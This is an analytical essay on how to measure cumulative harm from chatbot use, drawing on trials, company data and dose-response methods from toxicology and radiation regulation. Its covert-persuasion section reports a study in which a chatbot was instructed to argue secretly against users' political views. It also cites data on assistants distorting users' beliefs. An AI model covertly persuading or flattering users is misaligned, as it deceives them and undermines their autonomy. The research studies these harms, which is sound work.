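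Some of these effects grew with use and some did not. Users felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot over the three weeks, even though it forgot every conversation. But the gap between their inclination to ask the AI for advice and their inclination to ask friends and family narrowed early and then stayed narrower. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation made them expect that getting a friend or relative to understand them would take more effort. Some effects of flattery therefore appear at once, and a plain sum that gives the twentieth session the same weight as the first would misrepresent them. The three-week trial also used only one strength of flattery, so its results can't be used to draw a dose-response curve.

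### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Political persuasion is easier to measure than loneliness, and one experiment compared many small exposures with a single large one. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot, recruited 3,160 registered voters who had already used it for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups finished with a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

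The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. If opinions follow a bell curve, the campaign would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, and the conversation would move them to about the 64th. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the campaign shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the conversation by 21.

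Eight weeks had only a tenth of the effect of one conversation, but this is weaker evidence against accumulation than it seems, because the participants received very little covert persuasion. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, and 40 per cent of participants never encountered the subject. After five weeks only a third had encountered it, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to give the chatbot more chances to raise it. Participants whose chatbot argued in favour had an average of 3.0 conversations that included basic income, and those whose chatbot argued against had 1.8. In a typical one, the sentences that named basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

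The average participant therefore received a dose of roughly 130 words on basic income over eight weeks (about 2.4 conversations × 54 words), fewer than the open conversation contained.

The small dose doesn't fully explain the small effect, though. The 60 per cent whom the message reached had about four such conversations each (2.4 ÷ 0.6), or about 216 words in total, almost exactly the length of the open argument. Yet Velez and colleagues estimate that the campaign moved the people who received the assigned argument by only 0.068 standard deviations. The word count is rough, because it multiplies an average by a median and some mentions of basic income did not argue the assigned side. But if every word had the same effect, even half as many should have moved people by 0.18 standard deviations.

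Persuasion therefore doesn't seem to follow Haber's rule, at least when words measure the dose. A few remarks in a conversation about something else probably persuade less than the same number of words in a sustained argument. Some of the gap may also exist because the effect fades. People in the open conversation gave their opinions immediately afterwards, while those exposed to covert arguments might have met their last one weeks before. The effect was 0.099 among participants who had an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, and 0.059 among those who had one in the final seven days. People with recent openings may differ from the rest, so this comparison is only suggestive.

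Velez and colleagues looked for a dose-response relation. They replayed each participant's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opportunity to persuade them, then split participants into thirds by that prediction. The top third later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third was no more persuaded than the bottom third.

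This test was too weak to settle the question. If the overall effect of 0.034 were exactly proportional to exposure, it would be about 0.02 in the bottom third and 0.05 in the top third. The standard error for the whole sample was 0.018, and comparing the top and bottom thirds is much less precise, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a gap of 0.03. The weekly surveys showed no growth in the effect, but they are also inconclusive because, for most of the experiment, most participants had received nothing that could accumulate.

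The trial is good evidence that instructing an AI system to persuade covertly leads to little persuasion in ordinary use, even on a topic the researchers chose because it comes up easily. It also counts against measuring exposure by adding up words. It is unknown whether fifty covert arguments would have more effect than five.

A smaller experiment on the same platform, run before the main trial, gives some idea of how long such effects last. Researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The praise moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60 per cent of that effect (0.101) remained three weeks later. If the effect faded at a constant rate, it would halve in about four weeks, though the estimates at both points are imprecise. An effect that lasts that long could build up with weekly exposure.

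Users may also limit their own dose. Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less inclined to keep using it. A company that raised the dose would probably lose more users, ending their exposure.

### Why heavy use and distress go together

In all these trials the researchers decided what kind of chatbot people used. Much of the public concern is about how *much* people use one, and the evidence on that is weaker. The best-known trial is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three formats (text or one of two voice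 styles) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. Daily use averaged 5.3 minutes and ranged from 1 minute to almost 28 across participants. Because participants chose how long to spend, the trial can't show, any more than a survey could, that heavier use caused these outcomes. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI and the MIT team, therefore describes the links with heavy use as correlations, not causal findings.

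Heavy chatbot use can correlate with loneliness even if the chatbot makes nobody lonelier. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users are already lonely, and that half of them become heavy users because they want company, compared with a tenth of the other 800. There are then 180 heavy users, of whom 100 are lonely, and 820 light users, of whom 100 are lonely. Loneliness is more than four times as common among the heavy users (56 per cent against 12).

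Fang and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for participants' initial loneliness, which strongly predicted their loneliness at the end, but the adjustment doesn't account for events during the trial. A break-up in the second week, for example, could make someone both talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier by the fourth. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could have caused either change.

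Even randomised comparisons can mislead when they adjust for something that the assignment changed, because this can bring back the differences between people that random assignment was supposed to remove. When the analysis adjusted for time spent, people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. But voice increased the time spent, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 5.6 or 6.2 with voice.

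Even a longer study can leave it unclear whether chatbot use caused the harm. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey reported lower wellbeing and less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots may displace human contact, but they measured chatbot use, human contact and wellbeing at the same time, so isolation might equally have come first and led people to the chatbot. Use at the first survey had no direct link with wellbeing a year later once the researchers accounted for earlier wellbeing and later use.

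The study also lost 63 per cent of its participants. The results understate the harm if the people who fared worst were the least likely to answer again, and overstate it if people who no longer needed a companion lost interest in the survey.

Researchers could avoid most of these difficulties by randomising how long people may use the system. They might cap some participants at ten minutes a day, others at thirty, and leave the rest without a limit, then compare the groups as assigned, even if some people exceeded their cap. This would test the effect of a limit that a company could impose. Pushing vulnerable people towards heavy use would be unethical, but asking existing heavy users to cut down raises fewer objections.

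### Rates of distress in company data

Trials with a few thousand people can easily miss rare and serious harms. Companies can search far more conversations, and two have published rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show certain signs in a given week. Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which the company has also summarised, examines "disempowerment" in conversations with its assistant Claude. Disempowerment here means that an assistant leaves someone with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values.

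| Company | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Weekly users | 0.07%, about 1 in 1,400 |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | Weekly users | 0.15%, about 1 in 670 |
| OpenAI | Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Weekly users | 0.15%, about 1 in 670 |
| Anthropic | Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | Conversations | About 1 in 1,300 |
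| Anthropic | Severe potential to distort value judgements | Conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Anthropic | Severe potential to distort actions | Conversations | About 1 in 6,000 |

One user can show signs from several of OpenAI's three categories, so adding the percentages could count the same person more than once. The share of weekly users with at least one sign could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.37 per cent. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. Of 800 million, 0.07 per cent is about 560,000 people and 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million.

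When a condition is this rare, false alarms can account for a large part of the measured rate, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 500 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 300 of the other 999,500 would give a rate of 0.07 per cent, and three in seven of the users it flagged would be false alarms.

None of OpenAI's rates measures harm caused by ChatGPT. Some of the users they count would have been in crisis anyway, and some probably came to ChatGPT because they already were. To estimate the chatbot's contribution, researchers would need to know how the same people would have fared without it.

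A weekly rate also leaves out duration, which matters a great deal for cumulative harm. The published figure of 0.07 per cent of users showing signs of psychosis or mania in a given week could come from the same people every week, in which case a small group would have a very long exposure. It could also come from different people each week, in which case about 3.6 per cent of a stable user base would show these signs over a year (52 × 0.07), most of them briefly.

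Anthropic's figures come from about 1.5 million conversations in one week of December 2025. A Claude model rated each relevant conversation on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". In a check against human ratings, over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one step of the human rating. This is a loose standard for "severe", the rarest category, because the model could rate a conversation severe when a person would call it moderate, and the two would still count as agreeing.

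"Potential" means that a conversation could mislead someone. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that conversations had misled users, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. They regard these as probable underestimates, since a person who regrets following advice may never come back to mention it. User ratings wouldn't reveal the missing cases, because users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average.

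Sharma and colleagues argue that the harm from repeated instances compounds, because someone who acts on false beliefs may end up in circumstances that reflect those beliefs and make the next decision from there. They couldn't test this because privacy restrictions limited their data to single conversations. About 1,140 conversations in the sample (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort beliefs. These could have come from 1,140 people with one conversation each or from 114 people with ten each, and the second case would be much more worrying if the harm compounds. Anthropic recommends studying individual users over several sessions, interviewing them and running randomised trials.

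## Choosing a default when the dose-response curve is unknown

For most AI harms, nobody has measured the dose-response curve. Of the chatbot trials so far, only the one on warmth compared several strengths of the same behaviour. Until someone measures the curve for a given harm, a reviewer who has to score a system needs a default assumption about the curve's shape. The usual candidates are a straight line from zero and a threshold below which exposure has no effect.

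### Sharp personal thresholds and a smooth population curve

A no-effect threshold may be a poor default for a metric that covers many users, because their thresholds differ, even if a given user is unaffected by nine compliments and harmed only by the tenth.

Suppose each user is unharmed until their exposures reach a personal threshold, at which point the harm is complete. Suppose also that the thresholds are spread evenly from 1 to 100, so that 1 per cent of users have a threshold of 1, another 1 per cent have a threshold of 2, and so on. If everyone receives one exposure per round, each round harms another 1 per cent of users, until the hundredth harms the last of them. The population's dose-response curve is therefore a straight line up to 100 exposures, even though each individual's curve is a single step.

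The share of users harmed at dose d is the share whose threshold is d or lower. The dose-response curve is therefore steep where many users have their thresholds and flat where none do. If thresholds were spread evenly from 51 to 100, the first 50 exposures would harm no one, and each of the next 50 would harm another 2 per cent of users.

A straight line doesn't prove that personal thresholds exist, either. Suppose nobody has one, and each exposure has a 1 per cent chance of harming any user who is still unharmed. Ten exposures then harm 9.6 per cent of users (1 − 0.99¹⁰), which would be hard to distinguish from 10 per cent even in a trial with several thousand people. The difference is larger after fifty exposures. If thresholds are evenly spread, the users still unharmed all have thresholds above 50, so the next exposure harms one in fifty of them, compared with one in a hundred if harm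 is pure chance. If thresholds exist, a company could also prevent much of the early harm by finding and protecting sensitive users. That wouldn't work if harm is pure chance, because all users would be equally sensitive.

An even spread of thresholds makes the arithmetic easy but is unlikely in practice. Toxicologists often assume that sensitivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the middle user's threshold is 30 exposures and about two thirds of users fall between 10 and 90, one exposure harms 0.1 per cent of users, two harm 0.7 per cent and ten harm 16 per cent. That curve is smooth but bends sharply near zero. A reviewer who saw 16 per cent at ten exposures and drew a straight line down to zero would predict 1.6 per cent after one, which is sixteen times too high. So differences between people make a no-effect threshold for the whole population less likely, but they aren't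 enough to justify a straight line.

### Adding to harm that already exists

A better argument for the line came from the statistician Kenny Crump and colleagues (1976), in *Fundamental Carcinogenic Processes and Their Implications for Low Dose Risk Assessment*. People get cancer without the chemical under study. If the chemical adds to the same process that causes those cancers, nobody starts from zero. Let B be the background, measured as an equivalent dose, let d be the added dose, and let F be the curve that gives the share of people harmed at any total dose. Then

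added harm = F(B + d) − F(B) ≈ F′(B) × d

where F′(B) is the slope of the curve at the background level. Almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so if the slope at B is above zero, a small added dose does harm roughly in proportion to its size. The shape of the curve near zero no longer matters, because nobody's total dose is that low.

The bell-shaped thresholds above show how much this changes. Suppose that friends, colleagues and advertisements have already given every user the equivalent of ten exposures to flattery, enough to harm 16 per cent of them.

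| Exposures from the assistant | Users harmed, no background | Extra users harmed, background of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 10.5% |

When users have no background exposure from other sources, five exposures do about fifty times as much harm as one. Background exposure reduces that ratio to about five, which is close to a simple sum. The first exposure also does more than twenty times as much harm as it would without the background, because some users are already close to their thresholds. For example, someone whose friends have spent months praising a plan to quit a secure job may need only one more compliment to go through with it.

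Loneliness, overconfidence and depression all existed before chatbots, so the argument plausibly applies to many of the harms people worry about. It holds only if a compliment from a chatbot works through the same process as one from a friend, which experiments would need to test.

The argument also gives only the shape of the curve at low doses, not its steepness. In the example, a trial that tested only 100 exposures would find about 72 per cent more users harmed than in an unexposed group. A straight line from that result to zero gives 0.7 per cent per exposure, about a third of the true figure of 2.2 per cent. A straight line drawn from high doses can therefore understate the harm of small exposures as well as overstate it.

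The US National Research Council relied on this reasoning in *Science and Decisions* (2009), a report on how federal agencies assess risk. Agencies had long used a straight line for most cancers and a reference dose, which presumes a no-effect threshold, for most other harms. *Science and Decisions* objected to this split because background exposures, existing disease and differences in sensitivity can make a population's curve linear for harms other than cancer, even if each person has a threshold. It recommended one framework for both, with the curve's shape chosen from what is known about the mechanism and the people exposed. It also proposed redefining the reference dose as the dose at which a stated share of people come to harm. For a chatbot, this would mean replacing "safe below twenty sessions" with something like "one user in a thousand becomes dependent by the twentieth session".

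The argument fails when personal thresholds cluster well above the background, when repair is fully effective, or when nothing else contributes to the same process. All of these can be true of an AI agent that keeps trying to log in to a customer's account with an old password. Suppose the account locks at the fifth wrong attempt in a day and the count resets at midnight. Every account has the same threshold, so the first attempt locks no one out. The reset is complete repair, so the agent can make four wrong attempts a day for a year, 1,460 in total, without locking the account. The reviewer should count only the days with five or more wrong attempts.

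If customers sometimes mistype their own passwords, though, those mistakes form a background, and four attempts by the agent will lock out anyone who has already made one mistake that day. A useful first check for any AI harm is whether people already suffer it without the system. If nobody does, the background may be far below everyone's threshold, and the case for assuming a straight-line response is much weaker.

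### The Delaney Clause and the Red Book

In 1958 the US Congress adopted a default that doesn't require a dose-response curve. The Delaney Clause barred regulators from approving any food additive shown to cause cancer in humans or animals, at any dose. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Elicitation, describes the dispute that followed when the Food and Drug Administration invoked the clause against artificial sweeteners. Critics objected that the rats in the studies had received unrealistic doses, and public health advocates replied that better measurement was revealing harms that had always existed.

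Over the same period, instruments improved from detecting parts per million to detecting parts per billion. If a rule ignores dose, a better instrument can make an unchanged product unlawful. A rule against releasing any model that ever flatters a user would have the same defect, since a large enough test would probably find an instance in every model.

By the essay's account, several agencies that did estimate risks at low doses derived wildly different figures from the same studies because they extrapolated differently. Suppose 10 per cent of rats develop tumours at 100 units and people receive 0.1 unit. A straight line predicts tumours in 1 person in 10,000. A curve that rises with the square of the dose predicts 1 in 10 million, and a no-effect threshold at 1 unit predicts none. The rat data can't be used to tell which is right, because no rat received a dose anywhere near 0.1 unit.

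Industry and public interest groups both sued, and by the early 1980s federal risk regulation was losing its legitimacy. The National Research Council's response, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), became known as the Red Book. It divides risk assessment into four steps, which can be applied to a flattering assistant. Assessors establish whether flattery can harm users at all (hazard identification). They estimate how much harm each level of flattery does (dose-response assessment) and how much flattery users receive (exposure assessment). They then combine these findings to estimate how many users come to harm, and report the uncertainty in that estimate (risk characterisation).

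Deciding whether an estimated risk is acceptable, and what to do about it, is risk management. The Red Book insisted on keeping this separate from risk assessment, because an assessor who knows which answer the managers want may bias the result toward it, and managers can present a political choice as a scientific result.

A default doesn't fit neatly on either side of that division. When the evidence is compatible with both a line and a no-effect threshold, the choice between them depends partly on how much caution somebody wants. The Red Book acknowledges this and recommends that agencies write down their assumptions in general guidelines before they consider particular cases. That would be good practice for AI too, because a developer that picks the curve after seeing the data can pick the one under which its model passes.

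The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whom the essay quotes, called the new framework "massive overcomplication and overabstraction" and feared that endless refinement would become a reason to delay action on obvious harms. That danger is real, but the Delaney Clause shows that doing without a dose-response curve also causes problems.

### The dispute over low doses of radiation

Radiation protection has used a straight-line default, the linear no-threshold model, since the 1950s. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chooses its default by type of harm. It applies the linear model only to harms that occur by chance, chiefly cancer, where a higher dose makes the harm more likely but no more severe. For direct damage to tissue, such as skin injuries, it accepts no-effect thresholds and sets its limits below them.

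Direct evidence of cancer risk at low doses is very hard to get because about 20 per cent of Americans can be expected to die of solid cancers anyway. The NRC has calculated that 100 millirem a year, the limit for members of the public, raises the lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 to 20.35 per cent, as Pappas (2026) reports in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* Detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards would take two groups of about 200,000 people each, followed until they died. At a tenth of the dose, it would take a hundred times as many people. AI harms that are common without AI pose the same difficulty, and the largest chatbot trials so far have had a few thousand participants.

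When the response to low doses cannot be observed directly, the choice of default depends on mechanism. NRC staff, in a passage the agency quotes, reason much as Crump does. They argue that a no-effect threshold would require either that DNA repair be totally effective at low doses or that a single track of radiation be unable to do damage. The body's later defences against tumours can fail, and there is no reason to think they treat tumours from radiation differently from spontaneous ones. The argument from background also applies unusually well here, because the average American already receives about 620 millirem of radiation a year from natural and human-made sources, and an extra 25 adds little to that.

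Still, the agency acknowledges that cells may respond adaptively to low doses and that the margin of error at those doses includes zero harm. In 2021 it rejected petitions claiming that small doses are beneficial.

The current dispute is over ALARA, a rule based on the linear model. It requires nuclear plants, hospitals and universities to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable", in addition to staying under the dose limits. If every dose carries some risk, every reduction has some value, and ALARA requires the reductions that are worth their cost. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear model. On 1 July 2026 the agency proposed to drop ALARA but keep the dose limits. It would also keep the linear model in substance, because it found no alternative ready for use in regulation.

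The proposal would replace ALARA with a "graded approach" that ties specific duties to specific doses. For example, workers who may receive over 100 millirem a year would have to be trained, according to the American Institute of Physics' policy newsletter. For the public, operators would not have to do anything further about doses below 25 millirem a year. Between 25 and 100 millirem, they could weigh costs against benefits. Doses above 100 would normally remain forbidden, though operators could apply for higher limits in particular cases.

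The NRC's main complaint is that ALARA has no stopping point. Inspectors and operators came to treat any available reduction as compulsory, and operators often spend far more to avoid a unit of dose than the agency's own benchmark value. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist whom Pappas interviewed, agrees that "the 'reasonable' part got lost". Reducing one risk can also increase another. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gives an example in *As Trump boosts nuclear power…* (McDermott, Associated Press, 2026). A worker in a respirator and full protective clothing moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress, which could do more harm than the small dose avoided.

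The critics' best point is that doses are low today because of ALARA. Higley worries about keeping the workers' limit of 5,000 millirem a year without ALARA, which has kept the average dose well below it. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average limit of 2,000. The epidemiologist David Richardson says that, under the linear model, 5,000 millirem a year for a whole career gives an extra lifetime cancer risk of about 20 per cent. State attorneys general (2026) called the graded approach "nebulous" in their comment on the proposal, although the reform is meant to provide clarity. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists would improve ALARA instead of abolishing it, since it already allows trade-offs. The agency considered clarifying the word "reasonable" but concluded that this would not fix the problem for good, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026)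 also notes.

According to McDermott, the agency replies that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, and that industry practice will keep doses far below the limits. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the linear model that the agency has just reaffirmed. The current objective for radioactive wastewater is 3 millirem a year, and under the proposal no action would be needed below 25. The NRC's own risk figure implies about one extra cancer death among 10,000 people who receive 3 millirem every year of their lives, and about nine if they receive 25. Actual doses may well stay lower, since people live at some distance from the plants and high-radiation areas are expensive to work in. But that forecast depends on the industry continuing to behave as it does now, and the rule would remove one of the pressures to do so.

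The financial gain is also modest. The agency expects industry to save $9.53 million a year, while a single new plant can cost more than $30 billion.

The NRC does not appear to have issued a final radiation rule as of early December 2026, so ALARA still binds its licensees, although the Energy Department has already stopped using it. Comments closed on 31 August, and the NRC must answer the significant ones when it issues the final version, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. In July the agency expected to finish within months. The rule it completed in October covers a different subject, the use of government test data in reactor licensing (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data*, 2026).

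In the Red Book's terms, the NRC has changed its risk management but left its risk assessment mostly alone, which is legitimate. An AI developer could likewise accept that every flattering reply does a little harm and still set a level below which it makes no further effort to reduce the harm. It should then publish how many people it expects to be harmed at that level, and not describe the level as safe.

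### Applying this history to AI

The Elicitation essay argues that AI policy is about to repeat these disputes. Its title refers to PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals. Around 1961, toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and the company suppressed the evidence while the chemicals spread into clothing, packaging and water. The essay predicts that some AI harms will also build up unnoticed, in people who can't be individually identified.

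The central claim is that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions". The author therefore wants public bodies to invest in measurement before companies settle the methods on their own, and wants decisions about acceptable risk kept separate from the choice of method. The author thinks better measurement won't end the political disputes, and that experts who dismiss public anger will lose the trust they need. Gaps in the science also don't justify ignoring harms already in evidence, such as discriminatory hiring tools.

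The radiation case supports the central claim less clearly than the essay suggests. According to the author, the president's order instructed the NRC to adopt fixed limits based on thresholds, but the NRC quotes the order as saying that the agency "shall specifically consider adopting" them. The agency considered them, found that the evidence didn't support a threshold for cancer, and kept the linear model despite heavy political pressure. However, it proposed removing the practical duty based on that model. Anyone protecting a scoring rule for AI would need to watch both the rule and the duties that depend on it.

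The author concedes that the analogy with chemicals and radiation is imperfect. The number of chemicals to regulate is fairly limited and the physics of radiation doesn't change, whereas new AI models keep appearing and a minor adjustment can change how safe a model is. Restricting a system that produces text also raises questions of free expression that restricting industrial chemicals doesn't.

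The instability of AI models matters most when choosing a default. A dose-response curve measured for benzene decades ago still applies, but a curve for one version of a chatbot may not apply to the next. A default for a chemical can therefore be temporary, while AI reviewers may need one again with each release. The essay makes a good case for preparing to measure cumulative harm, but it offers no dose-response data for AI, so reviewers can't use it to determine whether a particular harm accumulates.

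### The cost of each mistake

Suppose an assistant gives each of its 100,000 users five mildly harmful replies. If harm is additive and each reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it, about 50 people come to harm. A reviewer who wrongly assumes that fewer than twenty replies have no effect will report that no one was harmed.

If the no-effect threshold is real and the reviewer wrongly adds up the replies, the report will show 50 people harmed when none were. The developer may then remove 500,000 replies that hurt nobody and that some users found encouraging.

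The second mistake is easier to notice. Users complain when an assistant becomes curt, and developers can see the harm the change did. The 50 people in the first case may never know what harmed them, and if 2,000 users would have had the same problem anyway, 50 more will be hard to see in the figures. Developers therefore tend to correct excessive caution, but they can neglect a small additive harm for years. This is a reason to lean towards the straight line when deciding whether to reduce the exposures from a single system.

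When comparing two systems, though, assuming a straight dose-response line isn't always the cautious choice. Suppose system A is the assistant above, and system B gives 100 such replies to each of 1,000 heavy users and none to anyone else.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Total harmful replies | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| People harmed if harm is additive | about 50 | about 10 |
| People harmed if everyone's threshold is 20 | 0 | 1,000 |

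B is five times safer than A by an additive metric. If the harm has a no-effect threshold of twenty, however, choosing B harms 1,000 people whom A would have left unharmed. If there is no threshold, choosing A because its users seem to be below one harms about 40 more people than choosing B.

If p is the probability that the harm is additive, A harms 50p people on average and B harms 10p + 1,000(1 − p), so B is the better choice only if p is above about 96 per cent. Other numbers would change that threshold a lot, but the calculation requires the reviewer to state how confident they are in the default and how many people would be harmed if it were wrong.

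## Building a metric for harms that add up

Once a reviewer has chosen a default curve, the metric should total each person's exposures separately and combine the results across people only at the end. A single sum across the whole service would be easier to calculate, but it would not show how the exposures were spread among users.

### One person's running total

For each person, the reviewer scores the intensity of every exposure, multiplies it by a weight, adds up the week's results, and adds whatever remains from earlier weeks:

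Dₜ = r × Dₜ₋₁ + Σ (w × s)

Here Dₜ is the person's total at the end of week t. The intensity s describes the reply itself and is never negative; a harmless reply gets 0. The weight w covers circumstances outside the reply, such as whether the user is about to act on it. The decay factor r is the share of an effect that remains from one week to the next.

Suppose r is 0.84, which leaves 59 per cent of an effect after three weeks. That is close to the 60 per cent that Velez and colleagues measured in their small persuasion experiment. One user's month of flattery might then look like this:

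| Week | Flattering replies | New exposure | Left from earlier weeks | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three of intensity 2 on everyday subjects (weight 1) | 6 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | One of intensity 3 on quitting a job (weight 2) | 6 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| 3 | None | 0 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| 4 | Two of intensity 1 on everyday subjects (weight 1) | 2 | 7.8 | 9.8 |

A plain sum would give 14. If half the effect faded each week, the final total would be 4.3. Nobody has measured r for most AI harms, so the reviewer should publish the result for several values of r.

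The formula uses only last week's total and this week's exposures, so an operator can keep one number per user for each harm and delete the conversations. This eases the privacy problem of following people over time, but it loses the order of events. One company's total will also be too low for anyone who uses several assistants, and Li and colleagues want safety assessments to cover such interconnected deployments.

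The user's total peaked at 11.0, but someone else's might stay at 11.0 for half a year. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI models that control robots, deals with the same ambiguity. A robot's cumulative safety cost can come from a brief spike or from a long period of hazardous behaviour, so the benchmark also counts the time steps that the robot spends inside a danger margin, such as the area too close to a hot object. A step counts once however many margins the robot is inside, and it counts even if the robot finishes the task without an accident. For a chatbot, the equivalent is the number of weeks a user spends above a stated total.

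The reviewer combines scores across people only after totaling each person's exposure. If the dose-response curve is a straight line, the reviewer can add the totals directly. Otherwise, the reviewer has to convert each person's total into an expected harm before adding.

Even a correct sum of harms to individuals may be incomplete. Ifländer and colleagues argue that harms to groups and societies differ in kind from harms to individuals and are not sums of them. If an assistant nudges a million voters towards the same opinion, the harm to each voter may be very small while the harm to public debate is large. A reviewer concerned about harm to public debate needs to measure it separately.

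### Giving intense exposures more weight

The formula so far treats two replies of intensity 1 as equal to one of intensity 2, as Haber's rule would. Toxicologists have a simple way to relax this, called the toxic load:

toxic load = Cⁿ × t

In the formula Cⁿ × t, C is the concentration, t is the time and n is an exponent estimated from experiments. When n is 1, the formula reduces to Haber's rule. When n is 2, doubling the concentration has the same effect as quadrupling the time. The formula is usually credited to the toxicologist W. F. ten Berge. *Concentration-time mortality response relationship of irritant and systemically acting vapours and gases* re-analysed the raw data from earlier studies of industrial chemicals and found that C × t did not always predict deaths well, while Cⁿ × t often predicted them very well. For chlorine, n is about 2.75.

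In the metric for flattery, the reviewer would replace s with sⁿ. With n at 2, the reply about quitting a job accounts for 18 of the month's 32 points of new exposure, compared with 6 of 14 when n is 1. Researchers can estimate n experimentally by looking for different combinations of session count and intensity that do equal harm. If twenty sessions at intensity 1 do as much harm as five at intensity 2, then n is 2, because 20 × 1² = 5 × 2².

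When nobody has measured the exponent n for a chemical, the committee behind the US emergency exposure guidelines assumes 1 to extrapolate from short exposures to long ones, and 3 to go from long to short. Among exponents between 1 and 3, these give the strictest limit in each direction. Someone scoring AI failures without experimental data could similarly calculate the score with the lowest and highest plausible exponents. No exponent can describe a harm that rises with intensity and then falls, as attachment did with the warmest chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

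An analyst can also count fading twice, once in a decay factor and again in n, because fading alone can make n look larger than 1. Suppose half of an effect fades each week. A steady intensity of 1 then produces a total of 1.5 after two weeks, the same total that an intensity of 1.5 produces in one week. An analyst who ignored the fading would need an n of about 1.7 to make the two cases equal (1.5^1.7 ≈ 2). If the metric already has a decay factor, the analyst should estimate n with that factor in place.

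A more serious problem is that people use chatbots in bursts. Researchers derived the toxic load from constant exposures, and there are several ways to extend it to varying ones. For an exposure of one minute at a concentration of 5 followed by one minute at 1, with n = 2, the ten Berge version squares each minute's concentration and adds the results, giving 25 + 1 = 26. Squaring the average concentration and multiplying by the two minutes gives 3² × 2 = 18. A third version treats the whole dose as if it had arrived at the peak concentration, which would take 1.2 minutes, and gives 5² × 1.2 = 30.

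*Are Toxic Load-Based Toxicity Models Consistent with Experimental Observations?* (Slawik, Silva and colleagues, 2016) compared five such versions with experiments in which groups of ten rats breathed hydrogen cyanide. An exponent of 1.36 fitted constant exposures of 10 to 30 minutes well. When exposure varied, the ten Berge version gave acceptable predictions for only 3 of 12 patterns, the best version for 5, and the peak version for none. If the formula fails this often for one gas and one species, an exponent from an experiment with regular daily sessions may not hold for a user who talks to a chatbot all night and then stays away for a week.

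### Combining different behaviours

Several behaviours may contribute to one harm. A user might become dependent on a chatbot because it flatters them, because it claims to have feelings, and because it discourages them from seeing friends. The hazard index puts such exposures on a common scale by dividing each by its own limit:

hazard index = E₁/L₁ + E₂/L₂ + … + Eₙ/Lₙ

Suppose a chatbot's flattery of a user totals 12 against a limit of 20, its claims to have feelings total 9 against a limit of 15, and it has discouraged one meeting with friends against a limit of two. The index is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.7. Each behaviour is within its own limit, but together they exceed the combined limit of 1.

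A 2024 US drinking-water rule uses the index this way, capping it at 1 for water containing two or more of four named PFAS (EPA, 2024). Water with 8 parts per trillion each of PFHxS and PFNA meets both individual limits of 10 but has an index of 1.6. In May 2026 EPA proposed to rescind the index and three of the individual limits (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *PFAS in Drinking Water*). The proposal was not yet final on 21 November (Jones, 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*).

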